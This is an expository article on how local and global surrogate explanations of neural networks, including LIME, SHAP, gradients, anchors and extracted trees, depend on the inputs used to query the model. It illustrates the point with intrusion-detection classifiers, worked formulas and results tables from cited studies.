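# Limits of local and surrogate explanations of neural networks, and their dependence on the inputs used

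## Two ways to explain a neural network from its inputs and outputs

A local explanation describes a trained neural network's output at one input or in a region around it. A global surrogate is a simpler model, often a decision tree, meant to stand in for the network over its whole range of use. Analysts build both in much the same way. They run the network on a chosen set of inputs, record its outputs, and summarise the resulting pairs in a form that a person can read. Most of these methods don't require access to the network's internals, so they suit systems whose owners keep the internals secret or whose parameters are too many to read. However, the result depends on which inputs the analyst chose.

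The target model is the model under study, and the query set is the set of inputs the analyst runs it on. The target model does not have to be a neural network, because the same methods apply to anything that returns an output for an input.

### A traffic detector and its two distributions

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of d values called features, and returns a label or a score for each label. In an intrusion detector, for example, the inputs describe traffic on a computer network and the labels are "benign" and "attack". Each input usually describes one flow. As Pekár, Plný and Hynek (2026) explain in *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning*, metering software creates a flow record by grouping packets that share a source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. (A port is a number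 that directs traffic to a particular program on a machine.) The software closes the record when the connection ends or when no packet has arrived for a set time, such as 30 seconds. The features are statistics over the group, such as the packet count, the total bytes and the gaps between packets. Encryption hides the content of packets but leaves much of the information behind these statistics visible.

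Developers train a detector on examples from a training distribution, often traffic captured on a laboratory network. Once installed, the detector receives traffic from a deployment distribution, with other devices and other attackers. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the available data do not represent, and a change of network can produce many of them. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports results for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on two public datasets. Accuracy was 95.08% on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% on TON IoT when training and test data came from the same dataset, but fell below 40% when the model was trained on either one and tested on the other.

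A smaller detector makes the mechanism easier to follow. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained a decision tree and three compact neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, a capture from a testbed of industrial devices. They then tested the models on two other captures, Gotham 2025 and WUSTL-IIoT-2021, without retraining. They kept only 16 features so that the three datasets would have a common form. Four are TCP flag bits, which mark events such as the opening of a connection, and four indicate the transport protocol. The remaining eight indicate which of four categories the source and destination ports each fall into: none, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, or higher.

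They used categories because exact port numbers can reveal which dataset a record came from, but the precaution did not work. Two of the best models relied overwhelmingly on the port categories, and the most influential category was about 96 times as frequent in Edge-IIoTset's attack traffic as in Gotham's, and 435 times as frequent as in WUSTL-IIoT-2021's. Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the dataset but is irrelevant to the task in deployment.

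### Scope and means

Surveys commonly sort explanation methods by scope, meaning whether an explanation covers one input or all of them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), for instance, lists the popular methods LIME and SHAP as local and "global surrogate" as global. Scope is separate from how a method explains, and a local method can also use a surrogate. The classification is sound, but it could lead readers to think that only global methods do.

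One way is attribution, which scores each feature by its contribution to one output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats this as a narrow problem within explanation, which also includes worked examples, rules and counterfactuals. An additive attribution needs a reference to compare against. If the detector gives a flow an attack score of 0.9 and a reference flow 0.2, the attributions divide the difference of 0.7 among the features. A reference with a different score would change that difference.

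The other way is to use a surrogate, a simpler model that the analyst fits to the target model's outputs rather than to the true labels. If an attack detector mistakes a backup job for an attack, a good surrogate for it makes the same mistake.

These categories can overlap. LIME fits a small linear model to the target model's outputs on altered copies of one input, so it is both local and a surrogate, and the linear model's coefficients are also attributions. A raw gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature at x, is also a local attribution, but it is computed directly from the network's derivatives, without a sample or a fitted model. SHAP divides an output among the features by a rule from game theory (Shapley values). It needs background data, which are inputs whose values stand in for features treated as absent.

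The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that analysts can average the results of most local methods over many inputs to describe a model's general behaviour. Hakim and colleagues did this when they ranked features by mean absolute SHAP value over 200 test records. In *GLEAMS*, Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024) instead fitted one surrogate to the whole input space, divided into rectangular cells with a linear model in each. The coefficients in a flow's cell explain the prediction for that flow, and an average over all cells ranks the features globally.

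Both rankings are "global", but they weight regions of the input space differently. GLEAMS weights each cell by its volume, so a large region counts heavily even if no real input falls in it. An average over 200 test records weights each region by the number of records in it. A feature could therefore come first in one ranking and near the bottom of the other without an error in either calculation.

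*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) defines local and global explanations in a way that makes the choice of region explicit. The paper approximates networks trained on people's recipe preferences, but its definitions are general. Given a region A of the input space, a simple model explains the network f on A if its error there is within a tolerance ε of the lowest error any candidate can achieve, and its complexity (for example, the number of rules or the depth of a tree) is below a threshold κ. For a local explanation, A is the ball of inputs within distance r of the input in question. For a global explanation, A is the part of the input space relevant to the task, for example the inputs on which people intend to use f.

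For a detector, that last region contains the inputs it receives in deployment, while the analyst usually has records from the training network. A tree fitted to those records is intended as a global surrogate, but whether it is one depends on inputs the analyst may never have run through the detector.

### The common recipe

In the code for *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying decision-tree explanations, global and local surrogates differ only in the inputs used. To build a global surrogate, the user runs the network on a dataset and trains a tree on the labels it returns. To build a local one, the user follows the same steps with a neighbourhood of inputs generated around the case of interest.

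Generalised a little, the recipe is to choose a query set, run f on it, choose a class of simple descriptions, and pick the description with the least mismatch. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts this into a formal scheme. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish.) An interpretability task there consists of a distribution μ over queries, a set E of admissible explanations, and a discrepancy D between the system's answer and the explanation's. The scheme allows queries about a network's internal parts as well. For methods that use only inputs and outputs, a query is an input x and its answer is f(x), and the best explanation is the member e of E that minimises

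$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[\,D(f(x),\, e(x))\,\big],$$

the average discrepancy over inputs drawn from μ. In practice the analyst averages over a finite query set.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, had already shown that eight local methods fit a recipe of this form. All of them approximate f by a linear model and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of mismatch they use. They include the raw gradient, which is the limiting case as the neighbourhood shrinks to nothing. The first three rows below follow their analysis.

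| Method | Inputs that count (μ) | Descriptions allowed (E) | Mismatch (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | one input with features switched off at random, weighted by an exponential kernel | linear models | squared error |
| KernelSHAP, a way to estimate SHAP values | the same kind of inputs, with weights from the Shapley formula | linear models | squared error |
| Raw gradient | Gaussian noise around one input, as its spread goes to zero | linear models | squared difference of gradients |
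| GLEAMS | points spread evenly over the full range of every feature | linear models on rectangular cells | poor linear fit within a cell |
| Extracted decision tree | usually a dataset at hand | decision trees | disagreement with the network's outputs |

Fidelity and stability, two common measures of an explanation's quality, are also defined in terms of this scheme. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the target model's on a stated set of inputs, so reporting a fidelity figure without naming the set means little. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the random seed or the sample changes. Both measures cover only inputs on which somebody ran the model.

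LIME generates 5,000 new points for each example it explains, according to Visani and colleagues. That is still a tiny fraction of most input spaces, since a dozen features with ten possible values each allow a trillion combinations. The 16-feature detector is a rare exception. Its four flag bits, four protocols and four categories for each port give 16 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 possible inputs, so an analyst could run all of them.

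### Two models that agree on the query set

Suppose two target models, f and g, return the same output at every input in the query set. Any method that works only from those outputs then gives f and g the same explanation, however much they differ on other inputs, because its only information about a model is the list of input-output pairs, which is identical for f and g.

For the claim to hold, the two models' outputs must match in whatever form the method uses. If the method reads scores, two detectors that agree on every label but not on the scores behind the labels do not qualify. A method that involves chance must use the same random seed for both models; otherwise only the distribution of explanations is the same. The claim also holds for methods that choose each query based on earlier answers, because the first query is the same for both models, so the first answer is the same, so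 the second query is the same, and so on. Agreement at x alone does not guarantee the same raw gradient, but agreement on any ball around x does, however small the ball.

The query set also includes every input, real or synthetic, on which the method runs the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models which agree in their predictions can receive different attributions. This is not a counterexample, because methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP also query many altered inputs beyond those on which the predictions were compared, and the models may well disagree on them.

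The industrial datasets provide a naturally occurring example. The WUSTL-IIoT-2021 export has no TCP flags, so Hakim and colleagues filled the four flag features with zeros. For any detector f on their 16 features, we can define a detector g that gives the same verdict as f when all four flags are zero and the opposite verdict when any flag is set. f and g give the same output on every WUSTL-IIoT-2021 record, so a tree fitted to those outputs is the same for both and has the same fidelity, which may be perfect. Yet f and g disagree on 960 of the 1,024 possible inputs.

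A surrogate can miss how a model treats rare inputs nearly as easily as it can miss how the model treats absent ones. The port category the models relied on most was reported to be about 435 times as common in Edge-IIoTset's attack traffic as in WUSTL-IIoT-2021's, so it appears in at most about one in 435 of WUSTL-IIoT-2021's attack records. An analyst who drew 200 of those records would on average find fewer than one with that category, and a surrogate fitted to them could miss the models' reliance on it. With 200 attack records from Edge-IIoTset, the analyst would easily find this reliance but would get a poor idea of how often it matters on the other network.

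A larger sample from the same source only partly solves the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, caused by too few observations, from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well even with unlimited data. More records help with rare inputs, but no number of WUSTL-IIoT-2021 records will contain a flag, so only different queries can tell f from g. The paper also proves that if some admissible explanation answers every query exactly, widening the range of queries can shrink the set of explanations that fit exactly but cannot enlarge it.

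### What the claim leaves open

An analyst who knows something about f in advance can learn more from its inputs and outputs. If f is linear in d features, for example, d + 1 well-chosen queries determine it at every input. In practice, analysts rely heavily on such assumptions, usually without stating them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that without them, a local explanation gives no tangible information about a complex function.

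The claim also does not apply to methods that prove a property of a whole region. An analyst who has the network's weights can pose a question such as "does any input within distance r of this flow change the verdict?" as an optimisation problem. If the solver finishes, its answer holds for every input in the region, including inputs the analyst never ran. Vidal and Ferry (2026) survey this work in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. Many of the problems are NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Solvers for mixed-integer linear programs, a central class of these problems, have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, but Vidal and Ferry still count scale among the main obstacles.

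The claim also does not apply to methods that read or alter the network's internals, because f and g can differ inside in ways that their recorded outputs do not show. But these methods have their own identifiability problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a toy network that copies a binary input X to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The output could come to equal X through A, through B or through both. All three explanations fit the network's normal behaviour perfectly, and preferring the smallest explanation does not decide between A and B. Forcing either node to 1 while X is 0 changes the output, which shows that both paths can affect it. It is obvious which nodes to force in this toy network, but finding interventions that distinguish between competing explanations of a large network is an open problem.

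## Explaining one prediction by sampling around it

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the best-known way to explain a single output using only queries to the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* on the premise that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near one input. How well LIME works depends largely on how "near" is defined.

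### LIME step by step

LIME first translates the input x into a short list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message. A vector z′ of ones and zeros records which parts an altered copy z keeps, so the original is all ones. The program then takes five steps:

1. It makes N altered copies of x by changing some of the parts at random.
2. It runs the target model f on each copy and records the output f(z).
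3. It gives each copy a weight that falls with the copy's distance from x.
4. It selects at most K parts and fits a linear model g to the recorded outputs by weighted least squares.
5. It reports the coefficients of g. A positive coefficient means that the part tends to raise the output.

For a classifier, f(z) is the score of one class, so each class gets its own explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the model g in a class G of simple models that minimises

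$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(\frac{-D(x,z)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

Here D is a distance, and ν is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weight π falls as copies get further from x. (Ribeiro and colleagues write the denominator as σ².) Ω penalises complexity, and in their version it is zero for up to K non-zero coefficients and infinite beyond that. Searching every set of K parts would take too long, so the program picks the parts with the lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits without the penalty.

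One example from the LIME paper shows why the method became popular. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut that its accuracy on held-out posts from the same collection did not reveal.

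### Altered copies of text, images and tables

To make each altered copy of a text, LIME by default picks at random how many distinct words to remove, then which ones, and deletes every occurrence of each. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that the copy's weight then depends only on the fraction of distinct words removed. At the default bandwidth of 0.25, their formula gives a weight of 0.50 to a copy missing half its distinct words and 0.02 to one missing 90% of them.

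For images, the parts are superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. By default, according to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), LIME makes each copy by selecting each superpixel with probability 1/2 and filling the selected ones with their own average colour. One of the paper's example images has 72 superpixels, so a typical copy loses about 36 of them. In a default run of 1,000 copies, probably none would keep 52 or more, so the "local" sample contains almost nothing that closely resembles the original image. The replacement colour also affects the explanation, because a patch of nearly uniform colour hardly changes when it is filled with its average. Its coefficient can therefore be close to zero even if the model relies on it.

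Tables are harder because there is no obvious way to switch a number off. The default program therefore needs a dataset as well as the target model. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, explain that the program divides each feature's range into four bins, each with a quarter of the data. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from a truncated normal distribution fitted to the data in that bin. The entry of z′ for a feature is 1 if the new value falls in the same bin as the original. A coefficient therefore describes the effect of being in a range, such as "packet count between 10 and 40", and two inputs that share all their bins get the same explanation apart from random variation.

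LIME draws each feature independently, so the copies don't preserve correlations in the data. In network traffic, packet count and total bytes rise together, but LIME can query a traffic detector with a flow that has thousands of packets and almost no bytes. No real flow looks like that, yet the detector's output for it still influences the explanation.

The default weights do little to keep the sample local. For tabular data, the distance counts the features whose bins differ from the original's. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default bandwidth as √(0.75d) for d features. With that bandwidth, a copy that differs in every bin still has a weight of e^(−2/3), about 0.51, compared with 1 for a copy that differs in none. Other accounts give the bandwidth as 0.75√d, which lowers the weight only to about 0.41.

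### How the width of the sample can reverse the sign

A function of one variable shows what is at stake. Let f(x) = x³ − x, and suppose an analyst wants to explain its output at x = 0. The analyst draws inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, runs f on them and fits a straight line by least squares. With unlimited samples, the slope of the line is the covariance of x and f(x) divided by the variance of x. The mean of x² is σ² and the mean of x⁴ is 3σ⁴, so

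$$\text{slope}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]-\mathbb{E}[x^2]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}=\frac{3\sigma^4-\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}=3\sigma^2-1.$$

At σ = 0.1 the slope is −0.97, so the explanation would be that x lowers the output. At σ = 1 it is +2, so the explanation would be that x raises it. The function, input and fitting method are the same in both cases. The sign changes at σ = 1/√3, or about 0.58.

A real run uses a finite sample, so the slope also varies between runs. For this function, the slope's standard error is roughly 6.5σ²/√n with n samples.

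| σ | Slope with unlimited samples | Standard error, n = 100 | Standard error, n = 10,000 | Variance explained by the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.97 | 0.006 | 0.0006 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 14% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.065 | 40% |
| 2 | 11 | 2.6 | 0.26 | 56% |

The table shows two errors that are easy to confuse. Sampling noise is the variation between runs, and a hundred times as many queries make it ten times smaller. Neighbourhood dependence is the difference between the rows. More queries don't reduce it, because they only make the estimate for the chosen σ more precise, whether that estimate is near −0.97 or +2.

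Both slopes are calculated correctly. The function falls as x passes through 0 but tends to rise over the range from −2 to 2. The slope of −0.97 better describes the effect of a tiny change, but it could be badly misleading for changes as large as those real inputs undergo. If an explanation gives the sign of the slope without the sampling width, the reader cannot tell what size of change it applies to.

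LIME's weights are another way to set the width. If the analyst draws inputs with σ = 1 but weights them with a bandwidth of 0.1, the slope again approaches −0.97, because the weighted sample behaves like a narrow one. This works well in one dimension. With ten features treated this way, the average weight of a sample is about 10⁻¹⁰, and a run of 5,000 contains practically no samples with substantial weight. Ribeiro and colleagues called their method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weights, but that can hold only while enough samples fall where the weights are large.

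### What the coefficients converge to

Because sampling noise fades with more queries, it is possible to ask what LIME would report if it had none. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, answered this for a slightly simplified version of tabular LIME and a linear target model, f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b. Their formula for the coefficient of feature j can be rearranged as

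$$\beta_j = a_j\,\big(m_j^{\text{in}}-m_j^{\text{out}}\big),$$

where the first m is the weighted average of feature j over the samples in the same bin as the original, and the second is its weighted average over the rest. They also proved that the coefficients from n samples lie, with high probability, within a constant times 1/√n of these values.

If the model does not use a feature, a_j is zero, so LIME's coefficient is zero too. But the factor in brackets does not depend on the target model, and it can severely distort the result. In one experiment, the model was f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, and eight other features were unused. The features x₁ and x₂ have equal and opposite effects, but their coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 at ν = 1. At ν = 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was zero, while that of x₁ was not. The two averages for x₂ are equal at that bandwidth, so taking more samples would not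 recover its effect.

The paper also shows that the surrogate's prediction at the explained input is generally wrong, even though the target model here is linear. This happens because the surrogate's inputs give only the bin each value falls in, not where in the bin it lies.

Their later paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analyzes the default program for any model with bounded outputs. When the bandwidth is large, as it usually is by default, a feature's coefficient approaches the difference between two averages: the model's average output over samples in the same bin as the original input for that feature, minus its average output over samples in the other bins. In both averages, the other features vary across the whole dataset. This difference is reasonable to measure, but it is closer to a global summary than the word "local" suggests.

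The number of bins can also reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. Suppose the data are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the model is linear, and the input to explain lies just above 0. With four bins, the input falls between 0 and 5, where the average is 2.5. The other bins average −0.83, so the explanation's coefficient is 3.33 times the model's. With five bins, the input falls between −2 and 2, where the average is 0. The other bins also average 0, so the coefficient is zero however steep the model is. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran this comparison with ten features, switching from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

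Dividing an image into patches, called superpixels, causes a similar problem. Garreau and Mardaoui considered a detector that outputs 1 when every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of about 1. If the shape is spread over p superpixels, each gets about 1/2^(p−1), so with four superpixels each gets about 0.125, even though the detector needs all four equally. The coefficients differ only because the segmentation has changed.

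Sign reversals like the one for x³ − x also occur with fitted models. Garreau and von Luxburg found one for a feature of a model trained on wine measurements. Mardaoui and Garreau found one in a text, where the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth near 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The coefficient is positive at the default bandwidth of 0.25, but Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

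For text, the theorem on sampling noise requires a number of samples that contains the factor e^(10/ν²), which is e¹⁶⁰ at the default bandwidth. No one could run that many queries, so the theorem shows that a limit exists but doesn't help in deciding whether 5,000 samples are enough. Repeating the run and comparing the results is a much more practical test.

### Whether the surrogate follows the nearby boundary

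The closed-form results suggest that default LIME will pick up broad trends rather than local ones. Laugel, Renard and colleagues tested this in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (2018). They trained a random forest on 1,000 points forming two interlocking half-moons, a pattern whose boundary bends sharply. They plotted the straight boundaries that LIME fitted for three points in different parts of the plane. The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in clearly different directions near each point.

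To measure the mismatch, they sampled inputs uniformly from a ball around the explained input and compared the surrogate's outputs with the forest's labels. They scored the surrogate by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random input from one class above a random input from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For the three half-moon points, LIME scored worse in small balls than in large ones, although a local method should do better close to the explained input.

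They tried two remedies. The first kept LIME's sample but narrowed the kernel, with a width tuned for each dataset. The second, which they called Local Surrogate, changed where the samples are drawn. It searches outwards from x for the nearest input that the model labels differently, then samples evenly in a ball around that input, so the sample includes points on both sides of the boundary. The results below are averages over the test sets of four public datasets, with a random forest of 200 trees as the target model. The radius of the scoring ball was 5% of the largest distance from the explained input to any point in the dataset.

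| Dataset | LIME, default | LIME, narrower kernel | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Moving the sample helped a great deal, while narrowing the kernel barely helped and did slight harm on the tennis data. This is good evidence that the location of the queries was the main problem in these tests. But Local Surrogate still requires someone to choose a radius, and it describes the boundary nearest to x. That boundary matters most for explaining what would change the label, and is less obviously the right thing to describe when explaining why the model's score is 0.95 and not 0.80. Laugel and colleagues also acknowledge that if the ball used for evaluation is too small to reach the boundary, the fidelity score is little evidence of how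 well the surrogate follows it.

### Gradients and anchors

The derivative of x³ − x is 3x² − 1, so the raw gradient at x = 0 is −1, which is also the limit of the fitted slope as σ approaches 0. Computing the gradient involves no sampling noise and no choice of width, but the result holds only at that point. The tangent at 0 predicts −0.5 at x = 0.5, where the true value is −0.375, and −2 at x = 2, where the true value is 6.

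Gradients also work poorly for some models. The output of a decision tree changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The 16-feature traffic detectors from the previous section take only zeros and ones as inputs, so a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a flag bit, which is impossible in a real packet. For images, Garreau and von Luxburg note that a gradient gives every pixel a score, which is too many scores for a person to read. A common variant multiplies each derivative by the input value, which always gives zero at x = 0, regardless of the function.

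LIME and gradient-based explanations sometimes agree, but they can also differ when both are used correctly. Garreau and Mardaoui found that for sufficiently smooth image models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a line from a reference image to the original, then multiply the average by the difference between the two images. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives LIME's limit for a text model built on attention, a mechanism that weights the words of a text against one another, and finds it quite different from gradient-based explanations of the same model.

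Anchors replace the coefficients with an "if-then" rule, such as "if the destination port is below 1024 and no flag is set, the detector outputs 'attack'". They come from the inventors of LIME and also rely on altered copies, as Garreau and von Luxburg note. A rule's precision is the share of altered copies satisfying the rule that get the same label as the original. Its coverage is the share of all copies that satisfy the rule. The search looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision exceeds a threshold, say 95%.

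A rule has an advantage over a list of coefficients because it specifies where it applies. But its precision is estimated from a sample, so both errors still apply. If a rule's true precision is 95% and 100 copies satisfy it, the estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points, which more copies would reduce. The choice of distribution is a more serious problem. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when x³ − x is positive, and we want to explain its "yes" at x = −0.5. With copies drawn at σ = 0.1, the rule "x is below 0" has a precision of practically 100%. At σ = 1 its precision is 68%, because the output is "no" below −1. The search would then need a narrower rule such as "x is between −1 and 0", which covers 34% of the copies.

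### Proposed repairs

In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) compared many variants of LIME on eight tabular datasets, using a neural network with four hidden layers as the target model. They measured fidelity as R², the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces on altered copies of the input. They measured stability by repeating the explanation with new random copies and averaging the cosine similarity between the resulting lists of coefficients, where 1 means the lists all point in the same direction.

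| Surrogate | California Housing: fidelity, stability | Ames Housing: fidelity, stability | Digits: fidelity, stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear LIME | 0.297, 0.999 | 0.865, 0.998 | 0.243, 0.980 |
| DLIME | 0.260, 1.000 | 0.751, 1.000 | 0.285, 1.000 |
| OptiLIME | 0.298, 0.987 | 0.720, 0.993 | 0.305, 0.968 |
| GLIME | 0.465, 0.999 | 0.913, 0.994 | 0.510, 0.990 |
| Ordinary decision tree | 0.890, 0.999 | 0.506, 0.996 | 0.440, 0.961 |
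| Neural decision tree | 0.960, 0.973 | 0.713, 0.990 | 0.577, 0.816 |

A stability index like this one detects sampling noise but not the explanation's dependence on the neighbourhood. For x³ − x with 5,000 samples, repeated runs would all give a negative slope at σ = 0.1 and a positive slope at σ = 1, so the index would be 1 in both cases. The index can also miss some of the sampling noise. The coefficient lists (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have opposite signs for the second feature, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98.

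DLIME removes sampling noise by clustering the training data and fitting a linear model to the real data points in the cluster nearest to x. Its stability was 1.000 on all eight datasets, but its fidelity was lower than linear LIME's on four of them. Choosing a method by stability alone would favor DLIME even on California Housing, where its surrogate reproduces about a quarter of the variance.

GLIME also deals mainly with sampling noise. It builds the weights into the distribution from which it draws, so that every copy counts, whereas LIME samples widely and then gives most copies a tiny weight. This also fixes a related problem in LIME's default program, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients. When the weights are tiny, the penalty dominates and pushes every coefficient towards zero. In the comparison, GLIME had higher fidelity than linear LIME on all eight datasets, and its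 stability was within 0.01 of linear LIME's. GLIME makes small neighbourhoods practical, but the analyst still has to choose the neighbourhood.

OptiLIME chooses the bandwidth for each input by searching for the best combination of fidelity and stability. The measured gains were small, and on Ames Housing fidelity fell from 0.865 to 0.720. The bandwidth at which a line fits best may also not suit the analyst's question. For x³ − x, a search for good fit would favour a very small σ, even if the analyst cares about changes of size 1.

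Bouyahia and Kalogeratos propose reducing neighbourhood dependence differently, with a more flexible surrogate called a neural decision tree. Their program fits an ordinary decision tree to the altered copies, rewrites it as a small neural network, replaces each yes-or-no split with a gradual one, and adjusts the network by gradient descent to match the target model. Flexibility can help because much of the dependence comes from fitting a straight line to a curve. Fitting a cubic to x³ − x instead would give x³ − x at every σ.

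The new surrogate had higher fidelity than linear LIME on all eight datasets except Ames Housing. The gap was widest for complicated targets. Linear LIME's fidelity often fell below 0.2 when the network had three or more hidden layers. But stability on Digits dropped from 0.980 to 0.816. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that the resulting variety of explanations may help uncover a more faithful one. That argument is hard to accept for an analyst who runs the method once and can't know which of the possible explanations it produced. A tree with gradual splits is also harder to read than a list of coefficients.

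The fidelity figures also need care because they are measured on altered copies, not real data. In the x³ − x example, reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance explained from 40% to 99.9%, although the method is the same. If each variant is scored on the copies it draws itself, part of a gain like GLIME's could come from a neighbourhood that is easier to fit. A fairer test would score every surrogate on the same inputs, chosen in advance and ideally real ones from the region the analyst cares about.

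## Shapley values and the choice of background data

Analysts choose LIME's kernel and bandwidth by judgement, and changing them can reverse a coefficient's sign. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes its weights from game theory instead. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), in which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, derives the weights that make the coefficients of a LIME-style surrogate equal to Shapley values. The analyst must still choose background data to replace the features that the calculation removes, and this choice can also reverse a coefficient's sign.

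### The formula

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 as a way to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. When the rule is used to explain a model, the players are the d features and the payoff is the model's output. Let S be a set of features, called a coalition, and let v(S) be the output when only the features in S are known. The attribution of feature j is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big],$$

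where F is the set of all features. The fractions look complicated, but they have a simple meaning. Imagine that the features become known one at a time, in random order. Then φ_j is the average change in v at the moment when feature j joins, over all possible orders.

The attributions add up to the difference between f(x) and v(∅), the output when no feature is known. Shapley values are the only division with this property that also gives equal credit to interchangeable features, gives no credit to a feature that never changes v, and adds the credits when two games are added. These rules don't determine v, so two analysts who choose different v can follow every rule and still report different attributions for the same prediction.

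The choice of background data arises because the model f needs a value for every feature. A detector with 16 inputs can't run on 15, and retraining it without the missing feature would produce a different model, which may rely on other features. So a program that "removes" a feature has to replace its value with one from somewhere else.

### Interventional and conditional values

The usual method fills the gaps from background records and averages the results:

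$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D}\big[f(x_S,\,Z_{F\setminus S})\big].$$

The features in S keep their values from x, the others take their values from a record Z, and D is the distribution of the background data. This is the interventional value function, also called marginal. The conditional value function instead averages f over inputs that share x's values for the features in S:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big].$$

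The two functions are equal if the features are independent and D is the distribution of the data, but they can differ a lot if the features are correlated. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives an example that is easy to adapt to network traffic. Suppose a flow's packet count is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8, and a second feature, the size class, is half the packet count rounded up. Let the detector's score f be the packet count, so that f ignores the size class. A flow with 8 packets is in class 4, and its score is 3.5 above the average of 4.5.

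| Value function | Credit to packet count | Credit to size class |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 3.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 2 | 1.5 |

The conditional function assigns credit to the size class because class 4 implies 7 or 8 packets, which raises the expected score from 4.5 to 7.5. This credit correctly reflects the information the size class gives about the score, but it would mislead an analyst who wants to know which inputs the detector uses, since changing the size class alone would never change the score.

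The interventional function avoids this, but it runs the detector on inputs that can't exist, such as 8 packets in class 1. Lee and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a loan model whose output, for every possible applicant, depended only on whether the applicant was over 50. The model also had a term that depended on life stage, but it took effect only for impossible combinations, such as age 35 with the life stage "older". KernelSHAP produced such combinations in 31.8% of its coalitions, and as the extra term grew, life stage increasingly outranked age. A method that estimated the conditional distribution still produced them in 4.8% of coalitions, because the estimate was imperfect.

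The problem isn't limited to this contrived model. Lee and colleagues tested nine datasets, most of them real, and found that roughly two thirds to three quarters of coalitions broke at least one known dependency between columns.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional function is the right one because dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input, and intervening on one input gives no information about the others. They also note that SHAP's theory used conditional expectations, while its software used interventional ones as an approximation. They argue that the theory should have used the interventional expectations too.

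*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) proposes a compromise in which analysts use interventional Shapley values to explain the model and conditional ones to explain the data. In its loan experiment, changing the features ranked highest by interventional values lowered the predicted risk of default much more than changing those ranked highest by conditional values. This is good evidence about which features affect the model's output, but weaker evidence about what an applicant should do, because a real change in income usually changes other features as well.

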